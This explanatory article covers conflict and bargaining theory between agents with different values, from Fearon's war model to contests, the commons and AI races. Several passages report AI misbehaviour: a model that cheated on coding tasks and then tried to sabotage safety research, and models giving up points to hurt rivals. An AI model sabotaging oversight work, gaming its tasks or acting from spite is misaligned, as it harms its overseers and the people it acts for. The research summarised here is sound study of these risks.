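# Value-destroying conflict between agents with different values

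## What makes a conflict destroy value, and why is that puzzling?

A value-destroying conflict is an interaction that leaves every party worse off than some other outcome they could have reached. War is the standard example, and strikes, lawsuits and trade disputes are others. In each, the two sides lose money, time or lives in a contest and then settle on terms they could in principle have agreed to at the start. Economists and political scientists study such cases with bargaining theory. Artificial intelligence researchers have adopted the theory because AI systems have begun to act for different people who want different things. In this literature, an agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of goals, such as a person, a government or a piece of software, and a principal is the person or group an agent acts for.

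*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) defines conflict as any outcome in a mixed-motive setting that is not on the Pareto frontier. A mixed-motive setting is one where the parties' interests partly clash and partly overlap, as almost all interests do. The Pareto frontier is the set of outcomes in which no party could do better without another doing worse. Two heirs who spend a third of an estate on lawyers are not on the frontier, because both could have had more by sharing that money. If one heir instead takes the whole estate, the outcome may be unfair, but it is on the frontier because nothing is wasted.

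The definition is broader than ordinary usage because it doesn't require anyone to attack anyone else. It includes wars and court cases, but also a fishing fleet that empties its own lake, and governments that undercut one another's regulations until all of them have worse laws than they wanted.

It leaves out two kinds of situation. In one, the agents have identical goals and still fail, which Hammond and colleagues call miscoordination. They built a small example from two copies of GPT-3.5, an older language model, training one on the American convention of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle and the other on the Indian convention of pulling over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes; untrained copies failed in 2 of 40. Both drivers wanted the ambulance to get through. A word between them would have fixed it, because an agent that shares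 your goal has no reason to lie about which way it means to turn. Hammond and colleagues therefore expect miscoordination to fade as AI systems get better at communicating, and do not expect the same of conflict, where greater ability may even make things worse. (Identical goals are rarer than they sound. Two agents who both want the same prize, which only one can have, have opposed goals that happen to look alike.)

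Zero-sum contests, in which one side's gain is always the other's loss, are also excluded. Every outcome lies on the Pareto frontier, so no outcome destroys value. Few real disputes are zero-sum. Even parties dividing a fixed sum of money share an interest in not fighting over it if fighting would use up resources.

### How sensible choices can end badly

Most of the theory assumes that agents are rational in an undemanding sense. A utility is a number that records how much an agent wants an outcome. An action's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For example, an action with a 60% chance of an outcome with utility 100, and otherwise an outcome with utility 0, has an expected utility of 60. A rational agent picks the action with the highest expected utility given its beliefs. Jackson and Morelli (2009) stress in *The Reasons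 for Wars* that those beliefs can be false, and that a leader's goals need not be material or good for the country. They also warn that so loose a standard lets one "explain" any act by saying that the agent must have liked it, so the payoffs need some natural basis outside the act itself.

Rationality in this sense does not keep agents on the Pareto frontier. The best-known demonstration is the prisoner's dilemma, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) includes a version without prisoners. Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one. Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one. Each decides alone whether to keep the cap or give it to the other. Say that each values the cap in hand at 1, the other's cap at 2, both together at 3, and no cap at 0. Bill's payoff comes first in each cell:

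| | Rose gives | Rose keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Bill gives** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Bill keeps** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Rose gives, Bill gets 3 by keeping and 2 by giving. If Rose keeps, Bill gets 1 by keeping and 0 by giving. So Bill keeps whatever Rose does, and Rose keeps for the same reason. They end up with 1 each, when they could have had 2 each if both had given.

That result is the game's only equilibrium, meaning the only set of strategies in which no party gains by changing its own strategy alone. It is also the only one of the four outcomes off the Pareto frontier. Even the lopsided outcome of 3 and 0 is on the frontier, because Rose can gain there only at Bill's expense. Any payoffs will produce the dilemma if each party does best by keeping while the other gives, followed by both giving, both keeping, and giving while the other keeps.

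In 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times, and the colleagues did not simply settle into mutual defection. The mathematician John Nash replied that this showed little about a single round, because players who will meet again can punish and reward each other. Albert Tucker came up with the prison story to explain the game to psychologists. In it, each of two suspects does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both confess than if neither does.

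The dilemma shows that rational agents can waste value, but Bill and Rose cannot negotiate, which is a major limitation in a model of war or litigation. If they could sign a binding contract to swap caps, they would do so and avoid the waste. States, firms and litigants do negotiate, sometimes for years, and some of them still fight.

### The bargaining range

The political scientist Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, introduced a bargaining model that most later work starts from. Two parties, A and B, dispute a prize of total value 1, which they can divide in any proportion. A deal gives A a share *x* and B the remaining 1 − *x*. If they reach no deal, they fight, and the winner takes the whole prize. A wins with probability *p*. Whoever wins, both sides suffer losses from fighting, *a* for A and *b* for B, both greater than zero.

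The fight here is the disagreement outcome, which is what each party gets if there is no deal. Its expected value is *p* − *a* for A and 1 − *p* − *b* for B. Each party prefers a deal that pays more than that:

- A prefers the deal when *x* > *p* − *a*.
- B prefers the deal when 1 − *x* > 1 − *p* − *b*, which is the same as *x* < *p* + *b*.

Any *x* between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b* satisfies both conditions. This interval is the bargaining range, the set of deals that every party prefers to the disagreement outcome. Its width is *a* + *b*, the total value that fighting destroys. (The range can be narrower when *p* is near 0 or 1, because *x* can't go below 0 or above 1.) As long as fighting destroys some value, the range contains some deals.

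For example, suppose the prize is worth 100, A would win a fight with probability 0.6, and fighting would leave A worse off by 10 and B by 20.

| | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected winnings | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Cost of fighting | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Value of fighting | 50 | 20 | 70 |
| A deal at 65 to 35 | 65 | 35 | 100 |

A will accept any deal that gives it more than 50. B will accept any deal that gives it more than 20, which leaves A less than 80. Both therefore prefer any deal that gives A between 50 and 80 to fighting, and the width of that range, 30 points, equals the amount that fighting would destroy. In Fearon's own example, two sides with even chances of winning can fight over 100 dollars at a cost of 20 dollars each. Fighting is then worth 30 dollars to each side, so every split from 31–69 to 69–31 leaves both better off.

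How much the damage matters depends on the size of the prize. If the prize rises to 1,000 while the odds and the damage stay the same, the range runs from 590 to 620. It is still 30 points wide, but that is now 3% of the prize instead of 30%, so a small misjudgement is enough to miss it.

The derivation doesn't determine which deal in the range A and B will reach. If A can make a single take-it-or-leave-it demand and knows B's position exactly, A asks for 80, and B accepts because it has nothing to gain by refusing. If B makes the offer instead, A gets 50. So A and B share an interest in agreeing but disagree over who gets the 30 points between those outcomes, and most bargaining failures start from that disagreement.

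### The puzzle

If A and B both know all this, the fact that one of them expects to gain by fighting does not explain why they fight. Suppose that A starts with 30 of the 100 points and B with 70, and that fighting is worth 50 to A and 20 to B. A would gain 20 by fighting, and many accounts of war would treat that as the whole explanation. Fearon objects that this gain explains only why A will not accept 30. B can hand over 20 points and keep 50, which is better for B than fighting. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) gives the general rule: in this model, when both sides know all the facts, the satisfied party always does better to buy the other off, no matter how large the concession has to be.

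Another familiar explanation, which Fearon takes from the international relations theorist Kenneth Waltz, is that wars happen because no world government exists to prevent them. This explains why states are free to use force, but not why they would choose war when a settlement would leave both sides better off.

A fight wastes value even when the winner is glad to have fought. If A fights and wins, A ends with 90, which is more than any deal in the range would have given it, and B ends with minus 20. Had B surrendered the prize instead, A would have had 100 and B 0. Fearon calls this *ex post* inefficiency, meaning that whatever the final result, both sides would have preferred to reach it without fighting. Before anyone knows who will win, the fight has an expected value of 50 for A and 20 for B, so a deal at 65 to 35 is better for both. Wars that leaders wanted and thought worthwhile are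 therefore as puzzling as the ones they stumbled into.

Labour economists had the same difficulty explaining strikes. Marginal Revolution's *Why are there strikes?* (2007) quotes the economist John Kennan on why there was no accepted theory of them. A good theory would predict when a strike will occur and how it will end. But then the union and the employer could agree to the predicted outcome at once and avoid the strike. A theory of conflict therefore seems to become false once the parties believe it, unless it also explains what keeps them from acting on its prediction.

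### What the result assumes

A bargain that both sides prefer to war may not exist if the prize cannot be divided. Fearon gives the example of the dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne, which led to the Franco-Prussian War. He accepted indivisibility as a logically sound explanation of war but doubted that it explained much, because parties can usually add money, as the United States did when it bought Louisiana and Alaska, or link the dispute to other issues. They can also allocate the prize by lottery, as Mafia families have done with building contracts.

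Powell went further and denied that indivisibility is a separate explanation. If A and B cannot split the prize, they can draw lots for it, with a 0.6 chance for A. The lottery is worth 60 to A and 40 to B, while a fight with the same odds is worth 50 and 20, so there is still a peaceful arrangement that both prefer. But there may be no way to hold the loser to the result, which is a commitment problem. Powell's argument looks right, and it leaves fewer possible causes of war between rational parties.

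The parties must also have no taste for risk. Two parties who dislike risk would rather split the prize than fight for it, even if fighting were free. But love of risk can leave no split that both parties prefer to fighting. Suppose each party's utility rises with the square of its share, so that half the prize is worth only a quarter as much as the whole. A then needs a sure share of about 71 to match a fight worth 50, and B needs about 45 to match a fight worth 20, but there are only 100 points to share. Fearon thought that few leaders had ever had such preferences, with Hitler as a possible exception. Powell's lottery works here too, because it lets the parties gamble without a war, a point Powell credits to Fearon.

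The parties also can't like fighting for its own sake. If A enjoyed the fight so much that fighting added 25 to its payoff instead of subtracting 10, fighting would be worth 85 to A. B would never concede more than 80, so no deal would satisfy both, and the fight would not be value-destroying as defined here. Spite, or enjoying the other side's losses, also makes it harder to find a deal that both would accept.

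Two further conditions are easier to overlook. First, the parties must agree on the odds, or at least have estimates close enough that the losses from fighting outweigh the difference. Second, keeping the peace must take few resources. Powell points out that many models leave out the resources spent on forces that deter an attack. If A and B had to spend more than 30 points between them, over the years, on guarding their agreement, a fight that settled the matter for good could leave them with more in total.

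### The main answers

Jackson and Morelli reduce the conditions for war between rational parties to two. At least one side must be able to hope for a gain from fighting despite the losses war brings, and something must prevent the parties from reaching an enforceable deal. Most of the theory is about what prevents the deal, and several explanations have survived scrutiny.

Two sides may fight because each has private information about its own strength or resolve and reason to exaggerate it, so they may be unable to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. They may also fight because they cannot commit to a deal that both would welcome today but one would gain by breaking tomorrow. Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, adds incompatible demands, as when A has bound itself to accept no less than 70 out of 100 and B no less than 40. Jackson and Morelli add leaders who do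 not bear the costs of the wars they start, and disputes among many parties in which every possible settlement can be blocked by some coalition.

A less settled explanation is that the parties stay in a bad equilibrium although a good one is available. *Striking for a Bargain Between Two Completely Informed Agents* models wage talks in which a fully informed, fully rational union strikes for several periods before signing, and neither side can do better by changing its own plan alone. Powell considers such equilibria a weak answer to the puzzle unless someone can explain why the parties would end up in the wasteful one.

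Conflict can also result from plain error. Fearon did not deny that irrationality matters, but he set it aside because nobody can tell how much it explains without knowing what rational parties would have done. The same comparison with rational behavior can be used for agents that are not states. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein (2025) applies it to a war between humanity and AI with broadly human capabilities. He argues that failures of information and commitment would be especially likely in such a war, partly because it is hard for people to measure what an AI system can do.

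## How much do differences in values matter?

In the 100-point example, A and B want the same thing, as much of the prize as possible, so a deal helps them only by saving the 30 points that a fight would destroy. Parties who want different things can often gain more from a deal, because each can give up what it cares little about in return for what it cares about most. A wide gap between two parties' values is therefore not, by itself, evidence that they will fight.

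### Gains from compromise

Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, imagines two movements racing to build the first AI powerful enough to let its owner decide the future. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, including the suffering in them. Animal welfarists want to end that suffering, even if that means eliminating most wild habitat. Each side has a 50% chance of winning and values winning at 100 and losing at 0, so the race has an expected value of 50 for each side, even without any losses from the race itself.

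Suppose the two sides agree instead that the welfarists may remove 60% of the suffering wild animals, as long as they keep some of every species and start with the animals the ecologists will miss least, such as insects that no large animal depends on. Many ecologists care more about diversity and big, majestic animals than about the number of termites, so they might value this arrangement at about 60. Each side then gets 60 for certain instead of an expected 50.

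The gain depends on the order in which the welfarists make their changes. In Tomasik's example, if the welfarists get *w* points, the ecologists get 100 − *w*²/100. The ecologists lose only 1 point when the welfarists gain their first 10, because the welfarists begin with the animals that matter least to the ecologists, but they lose 19 when the welfarists gain their last 10. On a graph, these outcomes form a curve that bulges outward, called a concave frontier. A fight is a gamble between the two ends of the curve, so its expected value lies on the straight line that joins them. The curve lies above that line everywhere except at its ends, so whatever the odds, some compromise is better for both sides than the fight.

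At even odds, the formula allows a deal worth about 62 to each side. If the welfarists have only a 20% chance of winning, the fight is worth 20 to them and 80 to the ecologists. The Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule for dividing gains, selects the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains. Here that deal is worth about 34 to the welfarists and about 88 to the ecologists, so the weaker side does better than by fighting but still gets much less than the stronger one. Tomasik accepts that compromises reflect the balance of power rather than fairness.

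A frontier can be concave because the parties need different resources. In another of Tomasik's examples, one faction wants to make paperclips and needs iron-rich planets, while the other wants to run simulations of happy minds and needs stars for energy, so they can swap planets for stars. The frontier can also be concave because a party's wants are limited. Someone who wants one immortal copy of herself has little use for a whole galaxy, and would trade a small chance of winning everything for the certainty of that one copy. Only one side needs to have limited wants, just as an insurer can profit from its customers' dislike of risk without sharing it.

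Some AI systems may be easy to satisfy in this way. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, gives the example of an AI that wants a grader to give its behavior a high score. Its developers could satisfy it with very few resources. Redwood does not expect this approach to work indefinitely.

### When the gain shrinks

Now suppose one agent wants only paperclips and the other only staples, both need the same steel, and each values every additional item as much as the last. If the paperclip maker has a two-thirds chance of winning a fight, it values a guaranteed two-thirds of the steel exactly as much as the fight. The frontier is a straight line, and a deal can save only the resources that fighting would waste. But if the staple maker can make staples with room for paperclips inside, it can offer to include some in return for more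 steel, and both do better.

Moorhouse and MacAskill discuss such cases in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay about whether trade between moral views could produce a good future. They call two views resource-compatible if the same resources can almost fully satisfy both. For example, if one group values only bliss and another mainly wisdom, they could create a society of beings who are both very blissful and very wise, which the essay calls a hybrid good. Two groups with equal resources gain from a hybrid good if it gives each group more than half of what that group could get by using all the resources in its own way. They should therefore pool their resources if each would get 70%, but split them if each would get only 40%.

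Forethought expects few worthwhile ways to combine views that are linear in resources, meaning that twice the resources always produce twice the value. The most efficient way to serve such a view is probably very specific, so anything designed to serve two of them is likely to serve both badly. By contrast, a group with ordinary ideas of a good life might be content with the Milky Way and leave every other galaxy to a group whose wants have no limit, in which case both would get nearly everything they wanted.

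Similar values can be harder to reconcile than distant ones. In one of the essay's examples, Annie and Bob want to worship different gods, while Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie and Bob want the same temples and hours of devotion, and both reject worshipping two gods at once. Each can probably gain more by trading with Claudia than they can by trading with each other.

Greater wealth doesn't necessarily make compromise easier. People tend to satisfy their limited wants first, so as they get richer, more of their remaining wants are unlimited. Forethought points out that a bargain made early could therefore turn out differently from one made after everyone is rich. Today's broad agreement on goods such as health may also be misleading, because health is useful for almost any goal. A society able to design minds in detail might find that the most blissful life and the life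 that satisfies the most preferences have little in common. All this is informed speculation, since no one has observed bargaining between agents with such vast resources, but it weakens the hope that abundance alone would end conflict.

People today also miss gains from compromise. In 2008, the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that charities on opposite sides of the gun control and abortion debates redirect the part of their spending that cancels out to a cause they both support. Tomasik knew of no organization that had done this, and suggests several reasons. Each side may think its money achieves more than the other's, and their work may not cancel exactly, as when an abortion rights group also runs clinics. Values that people hold sacred are also hard to trade. Offering money can make people less willing to compromise on them, although they may do so if the other side compromises on something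 it holds sacred.

### Preferences that favor conflict

The disagreements described so far are about how to use resources, and none of the parties cares whether the others are happy. Conflict-seeking preferences, by contrast, make conflict less bad for the agent who holds them. Spite is the clearest example.

Suppose A subtracts *s* times B's payoff from its own. In the 100-point example, a fight leaves A with an expected 50 and B with 20, so with *s* = 1, A values the fight at 50 − 20 = 30. A deal that gives A 65 and B 35 is also worth 30 to A, so A insists on more than 65. Without spite, it would have accepted anything over 50. In general, A's minimum is (50 + 80*s*)/(1 + *s*). If B is equally spiteful, the most it will let A have is (80 + 50*s*)/(1 + *s*).

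| Degree of spite | Bargaining range if only A is spiteful | Bargaining range if both are |
|---|---|---|
| *s* = 0 | 50 to 80 | 50 to 80 |
| *s* = 0.5 | 60 to 80 | 60 to 70 |
| *s* = 1 | 65 to 80 | closes at 65 |
| *s* = 2 | 70 to 80 | none |

When both agents have *s* = 1, each cares only about its lead over the other. One agent's lead is the other's deficit, so the game becomes zero-sum. A fight still destroys 30 points, but neither agent would give up anything to prevent it. Goodwill has the opposite effect. If each agent added half of the other's payoff to its own, any deal that gave A more than 20 would be better for both than fighting.

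An agent can behave like this without being malicious. Forethought mentions people who might want more galactic-scale art installations than a rival has. Someone who cares only about being ahead has *s* = 1, whether or not they wish the rival harm.

If only A is spiteful, A can profit from it. The midpoint of the original range gives A 65, and the midpoint of the narrower one gives it 72.5. B has to offer more because A now minds fighting less. But the range is half as wide, so a smaller misjudgement can start a fight.

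An unforgiving agent would rather punish its counterpart indefinitely than accept any settlement except the one it prefers. If A will settle only for 65 and B only for 45, they fight as if they had committed to incompatible demands, though neither chose to commit. Clifton thinks agents that lose nothing from conflict are unlikely, and treats pure spite and unforgivingness as the ends of a spectrum. Milder versions matter more in practice because they leave less room for a deal when the agents also have information or commitment problems.

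An agent's values can also make it risk-seeking, which can rule out any acceptable split of a prize. Tomasik gives the example of an agent that wants to build a single giant brain and values it in proportion to the square of the amount of matter in it, but he expects such agents to be rare.

### How an agent could become spiteful

Evolution can favor spite, even though a spiteful animal harms itself to hurt others, because natural selection favors animals that do better than their competitors. In a small group, an animal can do that by holding the others back. Suppose an animal can give up 1 unit of food to destroy 3 units of a rival's. If it has one rival, it ends up 2 units ahead. If it has 300 rivals, their average loss is only 0.01 units, so the spiteful animal falls behind the average by 0.99. Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable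 contest size*, showed that in finite populations selection favors behavior that lowers competitors' payoffs, and more strongly the smaller the population is.

Factors other than population size also matter. According to *How to study the evolution of parametrized games?* (2024), Morgan and Steiglitz got a similar result by letting selection depend on how each individual did against the opponent it actually met. Their "degree of spite", like *s* above, is the fraction of the opponent's payoff that an individual subtracts from its own. Hehenkamp, Leininger and Possajennikov found in *Evolutionary equilibrium in Tullock contests* (2003) that when rivals spend resources to win a prize, evolutionarily stable behavior can use up more than the prize is worth.

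Spite can also spread because it changes how others behave. DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, analyze a game that can represent two firms selling the same product. Say that the price is 12 minus the firms' total output and that production is free. A spiteful firm produces more than a selfish one because it likes to see its rival's profit fall. A rival that knows this produces less to keep the price up. If a spiteful firm subtracts a third of its rival's profit from its own, the profits are as follows, with firm 1's first:

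| | Firm 2 is selfish | Firm 2 is spiteful |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 is selfish** | 16, 16 | 13.0, 17.3 |
| **Firm 1 is spiteful** | 17.3, 13.0 | 13.5, 13.5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma over preferences instead of actions. A firm earns more by being spiteful whatever its rival is like, but two spiteful firms earn less than two selfish ones. Evolution in this market would also settle at a degree of spite of one third if firms could differ only in how much weight they give each other's profits.

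The result requires firms to see each other's preferences. Possajennikov's *On Evolutionary Stability of Spiteful Preferences* showed that only selfishness is stable when they can't. The result also weakens if a firm can fix its output and ignore its rival, or if newcomers can copy the spiteful firms' behavior towards outsiders while cooperating with one another. DiGiovanni and colleagues reply that these alternatives can take effort to learn and use. In their simulations, concern for others' payoffs, whether friendly or hostile, evolved again when agents faced many games and each rule that worked in only one game carried a large enough penalty. The same mechanism produces altruism in games where each player's effort helps the other.

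AI developers could recreate some of these conditions by accident. A developer who trains several agents together and keeps the one with the highest score selects for relative performance in a very small population. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, suggest that an agent could then come to want to harm competitors for its own sake, because doing so reliably went with a high score. They recommend selecting agents on absolute scores and replacing zero-sum games with other tasks that teach the same skills. Developers may be reluctant to give up zero-sum games. In *SPIRAL* (2025), training a small language model on them against copies of itself raised its average performance from 34.0% to 44.5%.

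An AI might also come to value punishment in itself by learning to imitate human behavior. Macé and colleagues think a wish to punish wrongdoers is nearly universal in people, while a general wish to harm others is rare. They cite a review by Joshua Conrad Jackson and colleagues, which found that people take revenge even on partners they know they will never meet again, when it cannot deter anything. Training may also fail to correct very harsh punishments. If the threat of such a punishment keeps everyone cooperative, the agent never has to carry it out, so training never penalizes the agent for making it excessive.

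Malice might also arise from training that has nothing to do with other agents. In 80,000 Hours' interview *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans describes a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks while Anthropic was training it. When the company then used it for real safety research, the model tried to sabotage the work. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* offers the explanation that language models learn bundles of traits that go together in human writing, so training that strengthens one trait can bring out others. The center, which works to prevent AI from causing vast suffering, now studies how spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness emerge.

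There is little direct evidence of spite in AI systems. *neuralFOMO* (Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya et al., 2025) asked eight language models to choose between ways of allocating points to themselves and another model. GPT-5-mini turned down 5 points for itself and 7 for the other model in favor of 4 and 2, a choice that makes sense for any *s* above 0.2. Llama 4 Maverick accepted losses to impose large penalties on its opponent, while Mistral Small consistently chose cooperative options. But the experiment presented the task as a 100-point evaluation and told each model whether it was ahead or behind. A model could reasonably have concluded that its job was to win, so the results show that some models will give up points to hurt a rival in a contest, but not that they would hurt others outside one.

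The same researchers gave the models envy questionnaires, but these deserve less weight because a model's answers may not predict its behavior. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) compared language models' choices in standard tests of preferences with their behavior in three games that set private gain against the common good. The tests did not consistently predict behavior in the games, but a model's behavior in one game did help to predict its behavior in the others. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) found rates of cooperation from 1.5% to 71.5% across 25 models, and attributes the differences to training. This suggests that developers' choices affect how models treat one another, although failing to cooperate is not the same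 as spite.

Removing an agent's spite could weaken its bargaining position. In the 100-point example, a spiteful A could hold out for 65, but without spite it might have to settle for just over 50. Macé and colleagues recognize this risk for AI systems that share human values but expect it to be small, partly because rivals may be unable to tell how spiteful a system is. In that case, spite wins no concessions and only makes fights more likely.

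### Costs to bystanders

The bargaining range depends only on what the parties stand to lose. If a fight between A and B also destroyed 200 points belonging to C, the range would still run from 50 to 80, and A and B would have no more reason to settle than before. If A and B are spiteful enough, even their own losses don't give them a reason to settle.

Clifton distinguishes conflict that is costly by human standards from conflict that is costly by the AI systems' own standards. The distinction matters when AI agents act for people. Suppose A and B are AI agents that became spiteful in training, with *s* = 1, while their principals bear each other no ill will. If the agents fight, the principals lose a total of 30 points, but the outcome isn't bad by the agents' own standards.

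C could offer A and B something in return for stopping. Tomasik imagines a group offering stars and planets to factions whose computations cause suffering, if they switch to methods that use slightly more resources but cause none. This works only if C has something to offer and can rely on the others to keep the deal. Animals meet neither condition, and Forethought adds that people could design digital minds never to complain. Others can bargain on their behalf, and if treating digital minds better takes few resources, even a small minority who care about them could secure much better treatment. But people who care can also be extorted. For example, someone who doesn't care about animals can threaten to mistreat them unless those who do care give in.

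Peace between A and B can be bad for C too, since A and B may agree to divide what belongs to C. Macé and colleagues conclude that fighting between AI systems reduces the value of the future for people mainly if at least one of those systems shares human goals to some extent. If none does, people lose whether the systems fight or make a deal.

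## How does competition waste resources without open conflict?

Suppose a regulator will award all 100 points to either A or B, and each hires lobbyists to improve its chances. The prize stays intact because they don't fight, but their lobbying can still use up more than the 30 points that a fight would have destroyed.

### Contests

Economists call this kind of competition a contest. In the simplest version, from the economist Gordon Tullock, each agent's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. An agent that pays for 30% of the lobbying wins 30% of the time, and nobody gets their money back.

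Let *V* be the value of the prize, *x* what one agent spends, and *X* what all the others spend together. The agent's expected payoff is

*V* · *x*/(*x* + *X*) − *x*

One more unit of spending costs 1 and raises the agent's expected winnings by *V* · *X*/(*x* + *X*)². The agent keeps spending until that gain has fallen to 1. If there are *n* identical agents, they all spend the same amount in equilibrium, so *X* = (*n* − 1)*x* and the condition becomes (*n* − 1)*V*/(*n*²*x*) = 1. Each agent therefore spends (*n* − 1)*V*/*n*², and together they spend (*n* − 1)*V*/*n*. For a prize of 100:

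| Agents | Each spends | Total spending | Average left for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 11.1 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |

Two agents who spend 25 each have an even chance of winning, the same as if they spent 1 each. But if B spent only 1, A's best reply would be to spend 9. A would then win 90% of the time and keep 81 on average, compared with 49 if it also spent 1. So low spending doesn't last, for the same reason that Bill and Rose keep their caps in the prisoner's dilemma.

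Economists call this waste rent dissipation. A rent is income that comes from holding a privilege, such as a monopoly, rather than from producing anything. According to *Free entry and efficient rent seeking*, by Higgins, Shughart and Tollison, the early literature assumed that rivals spend exactly a dollar for every dollar they capture. In Tullock's contest, spending only approaches that level as the number of agents grows without limit.

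Two agents can use up the whole prize if the contest is more decisive, for example if the higher spender always wins. Each agent could then beat a predictable bid by spending slightly more, so in equilibrium each spends a random amount between 0 and 100, and together they spend 100 on average. Baye, Kovenock and De Vries showed in *The incidence of overdissipation in rent-seeking contests* that rational agents' combined spending never exceeds the prize on average, but that in this kind of contest it does in 50% of individual plays with two agents, and in 44% as the number of agents becomes very large.

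In the laboratory, people spend fairly close to what the simple model predicts. In an experiment that Millner and Pratt published in 1989, pairs spent 56% of the prize on average, compared with the predicted 50%. Outside the laboratory, lobbyists often spend very little compared with what is at stake. *Rent Dissipation in Simple Tullock Contests* (Dickson, MacKenzie and Sekeris, 2022) explains both patterns by supposing that each extra unit of the prize matters less than the one before. For example, if two agents divide a prize in proportion to their spending, and each values its share at ten times the share's square root, together they spend about 7 on a prize of 4, but only about 35 on a prize of 100 and 354 on a prize of 10,000.

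Overconfidence can also push spending above the value of the prize. *Overconfidence in Tullock contests* (Santos-Pinto and Sekeris, 2025) finds that overconfidence always draws in more contestants, although very overconfident agents may spend less, presumably because they think a small effort will be enough.

Some of this spending may produce something useful, such as inventions when firms compete through research. Two lobbying campaigns that cancel each other out produce nothing useful.

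### Unequal rivals

Rivals waste less when they are unequal. Suppose each point A spends counts for as much as three of B's. In equilibrium each spends 18.75 points, for a total of 37.5 instead of 50, and A wins 75% of the time. B has less to gain from spending because it will probably lose anyway, and A needs to spend less to stay ahead.

The effect is similar when the agents value the prize differently. If it is worth 100 to A and 50 to B, A spends 22.2 and B spends 11.1. The total is only 33.3, but B now wins a third of the time, even though A values the prize twice as much.

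Dari-Mattiacci and colleagues (2013) consider what happens if rivals can trade the prize afterwards. Suppose both know that B would sell the prize to A for 75 if B won. Each then has 75 at stake, because B would receive that much after winning and A would have to pay it after losing. Each spends 18.75 on the contest, which is more in total than they would spend without resale. But A always ends up with the prize, so together they keep 62.5 instead of 50. Resale can therefore leave the rivals better off overall even though it makes them spend more on competing.

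### Overusing a shared resource

Agents can also damage a shared resource by competing for it. Suppose five people fish in the same lake, and each decides how many days to fish per season. If they fish *H* days in total, each day brings in 60 − *H* kilograms.

| Days per person | Catch per day | Catch per person per season |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 30 kg | 180 kg |
| 10 | 10 kg | 100 kg |

A group of five catches the most fish when each person fishes for 6 days. But if four of them do that, the fifth does best by fishing for 18 days, which brings in 324 kilograms and leaves each of the others with only 108. In the only equilibrium, each person fishes for 10 days, and they all work more and catch less than they would at 6 days.

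Individual restraint fails because most of the benefit goes to others. If one person goes back to 6 days while the other four stay at 10, that person's catch falls from 100 to 84 kilograms, and the others gain 40 each. The ecologist Garrett Hardin made this problem famous in 1968 with the example of a pasture open to all, and many readers concluded that only a government or private ownership could prevent ruin.

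Because they fish every season, the five could also agree to fish 6 days each and return to 10 days forever if anyone cheats. A cheat gains 144 kilograms in the first season and loses 80 in every later one. The agreement holds if each person values next season's catch at least about 64% as much as this season's. A fine could also work, but if inspectors catch only one cheat in 16, it has to exceed 2,304 kilograms, the catch from almost 13 seasons of honest fishing.

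The political scientist Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues gave groups of eight people tokens to invest in a shared resource. Each group would earn the most by investing 36 tokens in total, but theory predicted they would invest 64. People who could not communicate invested even more than that. When they could talk face to face, they earned much more, even though nothing bound them to their promises. When people could pay to fine one another, gross earnings rose, but by less than the fines cost. Groups that discussed the problem and chose their own system of fines did best, earning 90% of the maximum after subtracting the cost of the fines.

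Rules from outside can be less effective than communication. Juan-Camilo Cardenas and colleagues ran a similar experiment in Colombian villages that depend on forests. Villagers who faced an official limit, with a one-in-16 chance of inspection, took more than villagers who had no limit but could talk to each other.

Ostrom's colleagues also compared 229 irrigation systems in Nepal and found that farmer-run systems generally performed better than government-run ones. Long-lasting arrangements of this kind tended to have clear boundaries, rules suited to local conditions, monitors who answered to the users, and penalties that started low and rose with repeated violations. Ostrom's team found no group that relied on permanent retaliation like that in the fishing example.

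Many groups fail, however. In one of the team's comparisons, 11 of 44 groups of coastal fishers had no organization at all. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor-Tomás reviewed over 100 studies that tested Ostrom's list of features, and about a third did not clearly support it. Forests under local management were more likely to regenerate if they were small or medium-sized and had little commercial value. Some stable forests began to lose trees after governments handed over control without informing local users. Ostrom's findings refute the claim that users are always trapped, but they give less reason for hope when the prize is very large and the rivals are strangers who hide their actions.

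### Trading safety for speed

Rivals in a technology race can sacrifice safety as well as money. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI and assumes that whoever finishes first gains a huge advantage.

Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 0, teams don't care who wins, and at *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

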